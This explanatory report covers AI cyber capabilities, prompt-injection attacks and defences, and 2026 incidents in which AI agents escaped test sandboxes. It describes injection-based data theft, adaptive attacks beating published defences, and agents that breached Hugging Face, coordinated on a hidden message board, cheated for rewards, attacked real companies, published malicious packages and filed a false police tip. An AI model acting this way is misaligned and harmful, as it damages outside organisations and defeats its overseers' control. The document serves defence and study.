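The main argument for restricting access is that it gives defenders more time. Anthropic says Project Glasswing gives them "a window of time" to find and fix flaws before similar models become widely available. Once a flaw is fixed, even an attacker with a stronger model can't use it. Partners had found 10,000 severe flaws by June, which suggests that the early access was useful.

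But defenders still have to repair the flaws they find, and Anthropic says that checking, reporting, and repairing them is now the bottleneck. Suppose that partners find 10,000 flaws at once and programmers can repair 800 a month. There would be 5,200 flaws left after six months and 400 after 12. If programmers worked twice as fast, they would get down to 400 in six months. The value of a delay therefore depends on how quickly defenders can get flaws repaired and whether people install the repairs.

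Critics argue that restricting access mainly keeps good tools from defenders. Axios reported in August that many defenders have met high refusal rates on the leading models. Criminals who can use a stolen key, an older model or an open-weight one don't need to apply for a trusted-access programme, but a volunteer maintaining open-source software has to wait for approval.

Limited release also gives AI companies power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also need access to the best models. A well-known company with accredited testers and a legal department will qualify more easily than a new firm. The US government's role in reviewing applicants for Anthropic's top tier may also worry foreign organisations, particularly after the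 June shutdown.

Some evidence weighs against the strongest version of this complaint. Defenders used Claude Security, a product that then ran on the public model Opus 4.8, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, according to CyberScoop. Much useful defensive work evidently doesn't require a restricted model. The same article cites a joint report in which three security organisations warned that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to exploit flaws faster than defenders can repair them. That warning supports both a delay and giving defenders better tools in the meantime.

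Restriction probably makes most sense in the first few months after a new ability appears, when few attackers have it and most of the flaws it can find are unfixed. It becomes harder to justify as other models gain the same ability, because it still hinders defenders but does less to stop attackers. Anthropic seems to accept this. In June it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and by October it had opened its programme to individuals.

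At that scale, mistakes in vetting will affect many more people. Anthropic lets a rejected applicant try again after seven days. OpenAI's troubleshooting guide says people who fail its verification can't retry or appeal, so a mistaken rejection could leave an honest researcher with no clear way to get access.

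## Why does connecting a model to data and tools weaken its boundaries?

Vetting limits who can send requests to a model, but someone without an account can still influence an agent by writing text that it will read, such as an email, a shared document or a web page. If a planted instruction misleads a chatbot without tools, the usual result is a bad answer. But an agent that follows such an instruction acts with its user's permissions, so it may open files or send messages that the attacker couldn't.

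This can happen because a language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text, as with the office manager's request and the supplier's invoice. Software can label each part, and training can teach the model to give some labels more weight, but the model still has to interpret the labels along with everything else. In his NCSC article, David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its own authority. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable".

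How much damage a model can do depends on what it is connected to. Matsuoka (2026) argues in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that security staff should assess the model, its tools, its credentials and its memory as one system. A model that is slightly too easy to trick can do substantial harm if it has too many permissions. Even a deliberately corrupted model can't send data anywhere from a computer with no network connection.

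### The combination that makes theft possible

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) explained that an attacker can steal a user's data when an agent has access to private data, exposure to content the attacker could have written, and a way to send information out.

Suppose the office manager's mailbox contains confidential contracts. Her assistant can read them, along with invoices from outsiders. If it can also send email, a hidden instruction in an invoice might get it to forward the contracts. The assistant couldn't forward them without permission to send email, wouldn't see the instruction if it never read outsiders' messages, and would have nothing valuable to send if it had no access to the contracts.

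Each ability is useful, and a user may add them one at a time without noticing that the last one completes the set. Data can also leave by a less obvious route than email. In 2025 the security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Google's Antigravity, a programming tool that uses the Gemini model. As Willison recounts, text planted in an online integration guide could get Gemini to collect login credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them to the attacker's site through the tool's own browser. The programmer had only asked for help with the guide, an ordinary use of such a tool.

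Removing one of the three abilities prevents this kind of theft but not every kind of harm. The job applicant in David C's example wants only a falsely favourable score, which requires no private data and no way to send anything out. An agent with permission to delete files could also destroy them without sending a message.

An agent that saves planted text in its long-term memory may act on it weeks later, perhaps after its user has given it more permissions. Matsuoka describes how such a dormant instruction could spread through many agents and then make them destroy data together. Researchers have demonstrated the parts separately, but he found no public case of the whole sequence up to early August 2026.

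### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, and one of the company's AI tools helped them reach it. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises the company's account.

In June, an engineer on the team that manages Binance's wallets clicked a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that developers use to install other software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets.

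In September they posed as recruiters and interviewed a second engineer. Near the end of the interview, they told him to download a test assignment onto his work computer. The assignment contained malware that his security software didn't detect.

On October 20 the attackers used his computer to access an internal AI tool, and through it compromised the computers of the first engineer and a third engineer. The first engineer's computer held a token for deploying software. On October 29, working from the third engineer's computer, the attackers used that token to run a malicious script. The money left Binance's wallets in about four minutes.

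People disagree about how much AI mattered in the Binance hack. The title of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, overstates its role. Landymore points out that the first engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool when the tampered software got in, but a malicious advertisement can catch someone who wants any kind of software. Binance had dealt with that infection, and the attackers got back in through the fake interview.

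Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). The FBI blamed North Korea for the Binance theft, and security experts believe the country's hackers use AI to research and deceive targets, as Constantin (2026) reported in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*.

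Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, disagrees, arguing in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the new element was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. The other steps were a poisoned software package, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and he says "none of it required a model".

Segal's argument fits the published sequence of events better. Zhao may be right that AI makes hacking easier in general, and AI may have helped the attackers research the engineers or build the false recruiter's profile. But nobody has shown that the attackers needed AI in this case, and a company that has lost billions has a reason to emphasise its attackers' new technology over its own permissions.

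These accounts don't make clear how the attackers used the AI tool. They may have given it planted instructions, or they may have used the second engineer's access. In the second case, the attack wasn't prompt injection, and a filter for planted instructions would not have caught it because the requests would have appeared to come from an authorised employee. Either way, controlling one engineer's computer let the attackers reach two others through the tool. Binance has since rebuilt the tool, its access controls and the wallet system.

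Segal also points out that a fake interview gives the victim a reason to stay quiet, because an employee who reports a suspicious assignment has to admit to looking for another job on a company laptop. He recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who makes such a report.

### Teaching the model to ignore planted instructions

One way to defend an agent is to make the model better at recognising planted instructions. Developers can train it to favour the user's request over anything in a document. They can also mark the document's text as untrusted, repeat the user's request after it, or have a separate detector screen the text first. These measures are easy to add to an existing product, but Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) note in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that most of them depend on learned behaviour and so can't give a firm guarantee.

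*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks. The original papers for most of these defences reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The inventors had usually tested their defences against fixed lists of known attacks, or against automated attacks that weren't designed to beat that particular defence.

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, let the attacker adapt. Their programs proposed attacks, scored the results and used the scores to improve the next attempts. They also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants.

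| Approach | Defence | Success rate of adaptive automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Changing the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training the model on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Training the model on attacks | StruQ, Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Screening with a detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Screening with a detector | PIGuard | 71% |
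| Running a hidden test | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| Running a hidden test | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

The reported success rate against MetaSecAlign was only 2% for the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. Its designers could have seen those attacks in advance. Attacks that adapted to MetaSecAlign succeeded 96% of the time. In the scenarios where Nasr and colleagues compared automated search with human contestants, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants together succeeded in every scenario.

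These rates don't predict how often the defences would fail in everyday use. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and the programs attacking the detectors could see each detector's confidence score, which a commercial product could hide. The tests also differed between defences, so the table isn't a ranking. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. But many successful injections looked like routine business text, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block many harmless documents.

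Newer models resist fixed attacks much better than older ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and ran 949 test cases on each of five models. The attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases on GPT-4.1 and 24.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and none on GPT-5.5.

The formula used earlier for FAR.AI's zeros gives an upper limit of about 0.4% for GPT-5.5, but only for attacks like those in the benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that a stronger, adaptive attacker might still succeed. The Claude Opus 4.6 results described earlier show how much persistence can help an attacker. Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks in the benchmark, perhaps because it detected that the setting was built around attacks, and this caution may partly explain its low attack success rate.

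Even a 1.5% success rate could be enough for a thief who doesn't care whose data he gets. If he planted one message where 10,000 agents would read it, he would have about 150 victims at that rate.

### Separating the plan from the data

The alternative is to assume that planted text will sometimes fool the model, and to have ordinary software decide which actions to allow. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this by splitting the agent in two. It builds on an earlier design by Willison.

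A privileged model sees the user's request but not the contents of any email, file or web page. It writes a short program that lists the steps of the task. A quarantined model reads this untrusted material and extracts what the program needs, but has no tools. Separate software, called an interpreter, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

For the office manager's request, the program might find the supplier's email, have the quarantined model extract the amounts and payment date, check the arithmetic and create a calendar entry. If the invoice contains an instruction to forward her other invoices, only the quarantined model reads the instruction. The program has no step that sends email, so the other invoices are not forwarded.

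An attacker could still corrupt the data used in a legitimate step. If the manager asked for a reply to the supplier's billing address, a planted line might substitute a false one. CaMeL therefore records where each piece of data came from and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against written policies. One policy might forbid sending a contract to anyone outside the company, whatever address the quarantined model returns.

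The separation makes agents less useful. Debenedetti and colleagues first reported that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance as comparable to an unprotected agent's, but Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger loss on a different benchmark of 112 professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate of every model they tested, by an average of 21.6 percentage points across all models and 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

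CaMeL's drawbacks come partly from having to plan before seeing the data. An ordinary agent can open a file, see its layout and decide what to do next. CaMeL's privileged model has to write the program before anyone has opened the file, so developers must describe in advance what each tool returns. Some tasks, such as "do what Alice's email asks", don't fit this design at all, because CaMeL is built to prevent an email from determining the next steps.

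### When one agent instructs another

Many products now divide work among several agents, and Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that CaMeL's guarantee can fail in such systems. They built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection. One searched a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and the third coordinated the other two. A user asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack.

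The researchers had planted an instruction in the database. The database agent and the coordinator both handled it as data, so it didn't change what they did. But the coordinator included the summary, with the planted instruction inside, in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because text that one agent handles as untrusted data becomes trusted when it reaches the next.

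They also proved that, under mild assumptions about what agents can be asked to do, any such system with more than one agent and at least one source of untrusted data can be given a request that lets that data change the plan.

Their fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels to communicate. Instructions go through one, and anything that came from a tool goes through the other, where the receiving agent's privileged model can't read it. The interpreter blocks any instruction that contains data from a tool. Across the five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with separately protected agents and zero with multi-CaMeL. The additional loss in performance was small, at 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

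The researchers ran these tests without CaMeL's data policies, so the results show that planted text didn't add new actions, but not that it didn't affect the data. Another successor, *CaMeLoT*, uses temporal logic, a formal way of stating the order in which events must happen, so that software can check a plan before it runs. For example, a company might require a manager to approve a payment before it goes out.

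### Checking each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary agent but checks each tool call against rules that specify which tools the agent may call and with what inputs. One rule might allow Slack messages only to a particular person. The software blocks any call that no rule allows, even if no attacker influenced it.

Nobody could write separate rules by hand for every request, so Progent uses a language model to draft them from the user's task and update them as the agent gets more information. A planted instruction could mislead that model too, so Progent compares each new set of rules with the old one using a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. New rules that allow less take effect at once, but somebody has to approve rules that allow anything more.

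This lets Progent handle the request that CaMeL can't. Suppose a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in a colleague's email. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The colleague has asked for a summary of recent messages on Slack, so the drafting model proposes permission to read messages and post to Slack, and the user approves. The agent then looks up the user's Slack name, and the rules automatically narrow to that name. One of the messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox. Even if this leads the drafting model to propose permission to send email, that would expand the rules, so the user can refuse it.

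On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents stayed about as useful on both benchmarks. Only 6% of rule updates on AgentDojo needed approval. These figures can't be used to rank Progent against CaMeL, because the two evaluations used different models and attacks.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for controlling only tool calls, which lets through attacks that corrupt the agent's written answer. It also points out that the guarantee depends on how good the rules are, and that planted text might cause the update mechanism to loosen them. The approval step addresses the risk of loosened rules if the approver pays attention, but a company can configure Progent to approve every expansion automatically, which would remove that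 protection.

Companies that sell agents are under pressure to have them ask for fewer approvals, because constant interruptions defeat the purpose of an agent. Willison notes that in 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for its coding tool, Claude Code, on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Auto mode lets Claude Code proceed without asking the user about each action.

### Can anyone solve the problem?

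For some tasks, the most dangerous part of the problem is already solved. If the user's request settles the steps in advance, a system like CaMeL can ensure that planted text adds no new ones, however persuasive the text is. The low attack rates for CaMeL and Progent come from fixed benchmarks, as did the figures that Nasr and colleagues overturned. But even an attacker who keeps rewriting a message can't add a tool call when the steps are fixed in advance.

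The guarantee doesn't cover the accuracy of the data. The quarantined model may still return a false date or a misleading summary, and permission rules can't be used to check whether a summary is accurate. Planted text can also influence which of the approved steps the agent takes. If the plan is to pay an invoice when the figures add up and query it when they don't, a dishonest supplier may be able to push the agent towards paying.

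Open-ended work is harder still to secure, because the agent is supposed to take some of its instructions from what it reads. A colleague's email may contain a legitimate request, and an attacker can write one that looks the same. Someone has to decide which to follow, and a person asked to approve hundreds of requests will make mistakes. The damage can therefore only be contained, by limiting what the agent is able to do.

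That limit may be too restrictive for some uses. David C says that a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk "may not be a good use case for LLMs", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. The losses from containment were smaller for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which suggests that they will shrink as models improve. An assistant that can only read the office manager's mail and add calendar entries is already fairly safe, since a hostile invoice can at worst give her the wrong payment date. If she also lets it pay the invoice, the same false data could cost her company money.

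## How have AI agents come to enter outside systems?

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed incidents in which agents entered other organisations' systems while trying to complete a task. These incidents involved no outside attacker, unlike prompt injection, which requires someone to plant the instruction.

Most of these incidents happened during cybersecurity tests. In a common type, called capture-the-flag, the tester hides secret text (the flag) on a simulated network and asks the model to break in and find it. Developers usually switch off the classifiers that would block such work in a public product, so that they can measure everything the model can do. The sandbox then has to keep the attack inside the simulation. If the sandbox fails, outsiders have to rely on the model's judgement about where the exercise ends.

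### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, it knew an AI system was responsible but not which model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Their sandbox had no direct internet connection, but they could install software through an internal service that had one. From July 8, agents used previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet. Some then inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to their tasks.

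Between July 11 and 13, agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, including four code repositories. They gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. They also used four accounts on other companies' services after finding the login details exposed online. Inside OpenAI, agents took full control of a research cluster. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customer data.

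OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave messages for one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a review by two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents used the improvised message board in a week, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. An unreleased research model did most of the work, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

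OpenAI could have stopped this earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. Staff traced a June 27 security alert to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that the run could continue. A week later, the agents' heavy use knocked the internal service offline. Security staff found signs of a serious compromise, made repairs and let cyber tests resume on July 7, one day before agents got out again.

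The managers handling that outage didn't know how significant the messages were. Another alert, on July 19, led OpenAI to the agents, and the company told Hugging Face the next day. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder.

### Anthropic's search of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. On July 23, it began reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had entered the systems of real organisations in six of these runs, which formed three incidents. All six involved test environments from Irregular, an outside partner.

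Each was a capture-the-flag exercise. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. Anthropic also didn't tell Claude which systems it could attack.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It attacked that company, obtained login details, accessed several hundred rows of data from a live database, and deleted records. In all four runs, it eventually identified the company as real but did not stop for that reason.

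In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. PyPI removed it within about an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors that scan new packages. The model reached a vendor's live database through one of these systems.

In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was unrelated to the exercise.

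Anthropic's first search had missed some records. In August, while assembling material for METR, the company found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of model activity and had Claude review 9.2 million of them more closely. In September, it reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that it had found no further cases as serious. The total was seven runs in four incidents.

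Other developers had similar problems. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had entered another company's systems during testing, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. In September, Google confirmed a case that The Indian Express covered in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. One company's carelessness does not adequately explain incidents at four developers.

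### Agents with permission to go online

The incident at UK AISI was different because the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access. AISI ran one capture-the-flag challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations without the testers' approval. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published a report on August 4.

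Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It stayed within those limits in the other 34 runs, which had the same internet access.

Agents have also overstepped on tasks unrelated to hacking. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude ran commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, obtained data that required a fee or an access token, or worked around limits in its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers these actions much less serious than the break-ins and says they had minimal effect. It briefed the White House and notified each agency.

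One of the forms was for tips on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude Haiku 4.5 came to the site on July 18 while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

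Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. It had not told the model to avoid forms, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out. A stricter rule would have prevented the false tip, but a person given the same instructions would be unlikely to invent evidence about a murder.

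In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

### Faulty infrastructure or poor judgement?

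One explanation for these incidents is that people built or ran the test environments badly. The other is that the models made bad decisions when they had the chance. In July, Anthropic leaned towards the first explanation, arguing that Claude could reasonably mistake real companies for part of the exercise because it had been told there was no internet.

The evidence for infrastructure errors is strong. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, but didn't run it on the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in a later check, the current version of this software would have alerted security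 staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

But Anthropic changed its view in September. It said it had relied too much on what Claude claimed to believe, and that the models had also shown biased reasoning and recklessness. Three experiments with Mythos 5 support this.

Anthropic's researchers took the evidence that Mythos 5 had received during the PyPI incident and showed it to fresh copies of the model, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its steps. The model could evidently recognise signs of a real system, but was much worse at doing so during the task.

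The researchers also replayed the incident from a point just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took actions outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays either way. Telling it explicitly that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

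In another set of replays, the researchers reminded the model that it could touch only the systems named in its task. It stopped at once in 90% of cases when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Without a reminder, it never stopped. An instruction given at the start of a run lasting many hours may therefore have little effect by the end.

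These percentages are approximate. The replays began partway through a record that already contained bad behaviour, which may have encouraged more of it, and other AI models graded most of the results. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage, because the same grader graded both conditions.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It correctly identified the company as real but assumed it had permission to attack. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that it lacked permission. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented that incident, which supports the infrastructure explanation.

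In July, Anthropic had been somewhat encouraged by the research model that stopped by itself. But when the researchers replayed that run, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by chance. Tests of newer models offer somewhat better evidence of progress. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation, so it is unclear how they would behave on the real internet.

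Some of OpenAI's agents also showed poor judgement. One recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task and paused. Another then posted "GO" on the message board, and the first treated this as permission. Other agents refused to take part, and a few objected to particular tactics. The agents had similar access, so access alone can't explain why some attacked and others declined.

OpenAI traces part of the problem to training. Earlier in its development, the research model had sometimes earned rewards by cheating, for example by searching for hidden files, and this behaviour became more common as training continued. The company had also trained the model to be persistent, which is useful unless an agent can't complete its task. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the Hugging Face incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents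 discussed on the message board during the incident.

Many agents had already worked out the right flag by cheating. They kept going because they had read that the benchmark also checks how a model found the flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack on Hugging Face didn't improve their scores.

Both explanations are therefore right, and most of the incidents would not have happened without both failures. The infrastructure determined whether an agent could reach an outsider, but what it did next depended on its judgement. AISI's test separates the two most clearly, because nobody had left the connection open by accident and Mythos 5 still overstepped in about a fifth of its runs. OpenAI's incident also shows that a sandbox may not contain an agent with poor judgement and enough skill, because the agent can look for flaws in it.

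The conditions of a test can also change a model's behaviour. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. Adding ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could reduce that rate more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring for ordinary ChatGPT users, but a risk remains wherever someone runs the same model without those additions.

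### What the share of affected runs means

The six runs in Anthropic's first review were about one in 23,500, or 0.004%. The share for Mythos 5 in AISI's test was 21%, almost 5,000 times as high.

The two figures measure different things. Anthropic counted every evaluation run in which Claude could have reached the internet, across all tasks and Claude models. AISI counted runs of one difficult challenge by one model with an open connection. Anthropic's figure shows that break-ins were rare across its testing as a whole, but not how likely one is when a model is stuck on a task and can reach a real target. Four of the six runs with break-ins came from the same exercise, which suggests that the risk was concentrated in a few badly designed tests.

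AISI's figure is closer to that conditional risk, but it comes from only 43 runs, so its 95% Wilson confidence interval is wide, from about 11% to 35%. The rate also varied by model, as the other models in AISI's test overstepped in only one of their 79 runs.

Neither share can be used to estimate how often a customer's agent will break into an outside system, because the models in these tests had instructions to attack and lacked their usual safeguards. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The website cases suggest that agents do overstep in milder ways during ordinary tasks, but Anthropic gave no rate for this.

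A low share can still mean a lot of harm. One Mythos 5 run affected 15 outside systems. At OpenAI, agents shared what they had learned, so one agent's discovery made hundreds of others more dangerous. The simple formula for repeated attempts would badly underestimate the risk in that case.

### How long the affected organisations waited

Some organisations waited months to learn that someone else's AI agent had been in their systems. The table gives the dates in 2026.

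| Incident | When it happened | When the organisation learned whose agent was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | July 27, for the two organisations that Anthropic could reach |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | Between August and September 9 |
| Medicare portal | June | September |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | October 7 |

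In Anthropic's first three incidents, nearly all of the delay in notifying the organisations came before the company knew what had happened. It identified the incidents on July 24 and notified the organisations three days later. The earliest had gone unnoticed since April because neither Anthropic nor Irregular had checked the records closely enough.

The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the break-ins, so they had no reason to replace stolen passwords or check their data until Anthropic contacted them. Hugging Face's own staff had found and stopped the intrusion there, but they spent several days investigating without knowing who the attacker was.

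A developer may need time to confirm what its agent did, and may have good reason not to name the victim publicly. Anthropic withheld names in its October report partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organisations' systems. That reason doesn't justify a delay in telling the organisations privately. Philadelphia's police called the time it took to detect and report the false tip "unacceptable", and said technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

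A developer also can't warn anyone about an intrusion if it doesn't recognise that its own agents are responsible. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data.

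## How can the systems around a model be hardened?

Better judgement by the models would have prevented many of these break-ins. A closed network connection would also have prevented several of them, and engineers can check whether a connection is closed. Engineers who harden the system around a model assume that the model will sometimes do the wrong thing, because an attacker misled it, it made a mistake, or its training was faulty. They then use ordinary software to limit the damage.

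*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and five other institutions, compares an AI model to a program running on an operating system. The operating system doesn't trust the program to leave other users' files alone, so it checks each request against a set of permissions. The researchers want agents to work the same way. The model would request an action, and separate software, called a reference monitor, would allow or block it under a written policy.

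They use the term "trusted computing base" for everything that has to work correctly for this check to hold. It includes the operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the monitor, but not the model. They also advise against relying on a second language model as the monitor, since planted text could mislead that model too.

### Five principles from older computer security

The researchers take five principles from decades of work on securing ordinary computers, including least privilege, tamper resistance and complete mediation. Least privilege means an agent gets only the permissions its task needs. Tamper resistance stops the agent from changing the software that controls it, such as its list of permitted commands. Complete mediation means every request is checked, including those that take an indirect route.

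Secure information flow means controlling where data can go after the agent has read it. An agent that needs to open a contract, for example, may have no reason to post it on a website. The last principle is that people are a weak link. Users approve warnings they don't understand, administrators grant too many permissions, and programmers write bugs, so a good design accounts for these mistakes.

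The 2026 survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* also recommends least privilege and complete mediation, along with combining several protections so that security doesn't depend on any single one.

### Eleven attacks on real products

To support their case, the researchers reviewed eleven attacks that security specialists had demonstrated on real AI products. In each attack, text from outside misled the agent. The products included the programming tools Cursor, Devin, Amp and Claude Code, as well as Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser.

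| Product | What the attack did | Possible defence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Leaked a user's emails through a link | Screen links, and ask before opening sensitive data | Nobody can list every safe web address |
| ChatGPT app for Mac | Planted text in the app's memory, which then leaked all later conversations | Keep outside text out of the memory | The right rules depend on the task |
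| ChatGPT Operator | Copied personal details from a logged-in site to the attacker's page | Control where data can go | Tracking data through a model is an unsolved problem |
| Claude Code | Leaked secret keys through a command that needed no approval | Restrict commands and their inputs | The agent's needs change during a task |
| Cursor | Leaked credentials after reading a work ticket | Limit access to the current project's files | Tight limits can block useful work |
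| Devin (two attacks) | Put all its files online; leaked secret keys | Restrict what it can publish and which servers it can contact | A safe list may differ for each task |
| Amp | Changed its own settings to run unauthorised commands | Lock the settings | A person has to approve legitimate changes |
| DeepSeek | Let an attacker take over a user's account | Keep uploaded files separate from web code | Agents need to act on some outside content |
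| Command-line tools that use a model | Triggered unauthorised actions in the user's terminal | Remove dangerous codes from the output | Each type of output needs its own filter |
| Agents that operate a computer | Ran an attacker's command after following steps on a web page | Ask before web content reaches system tools | Users have to judge what is safe |

By the researchers' count, secure information flow failed in all eleven attacks, least privilege in six, complete mediation in three, and tamper resistance and the human principle in two each. These counts involve some judgement. For example, the description of the ChatGPT memory attack also mentions excessive privilege, but the attack isn't counted as a failure of least privilege.

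The sample is also narrow. Ten of the eleven attacks come from the blog of one researcher, Johann Rehberger, who often looks for ways to steal data, so it isn't surprising that they all involve data going where it shouldn't. The review shows that old principles can explain new failures, but not how common each failure is. The researchers also argued that the defences would have helped, but didn't rebuild the products to test this.

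Information flow is the hardest of the five principles to apply. Ordinary software can label each piece of data and track the labels as the data moves. But a model mixes everything it reads, so for now the software has to assume that an answer contains something from every input:

labels on the answer = labels on input 1 ∪ labels on input 2 ∪ ...

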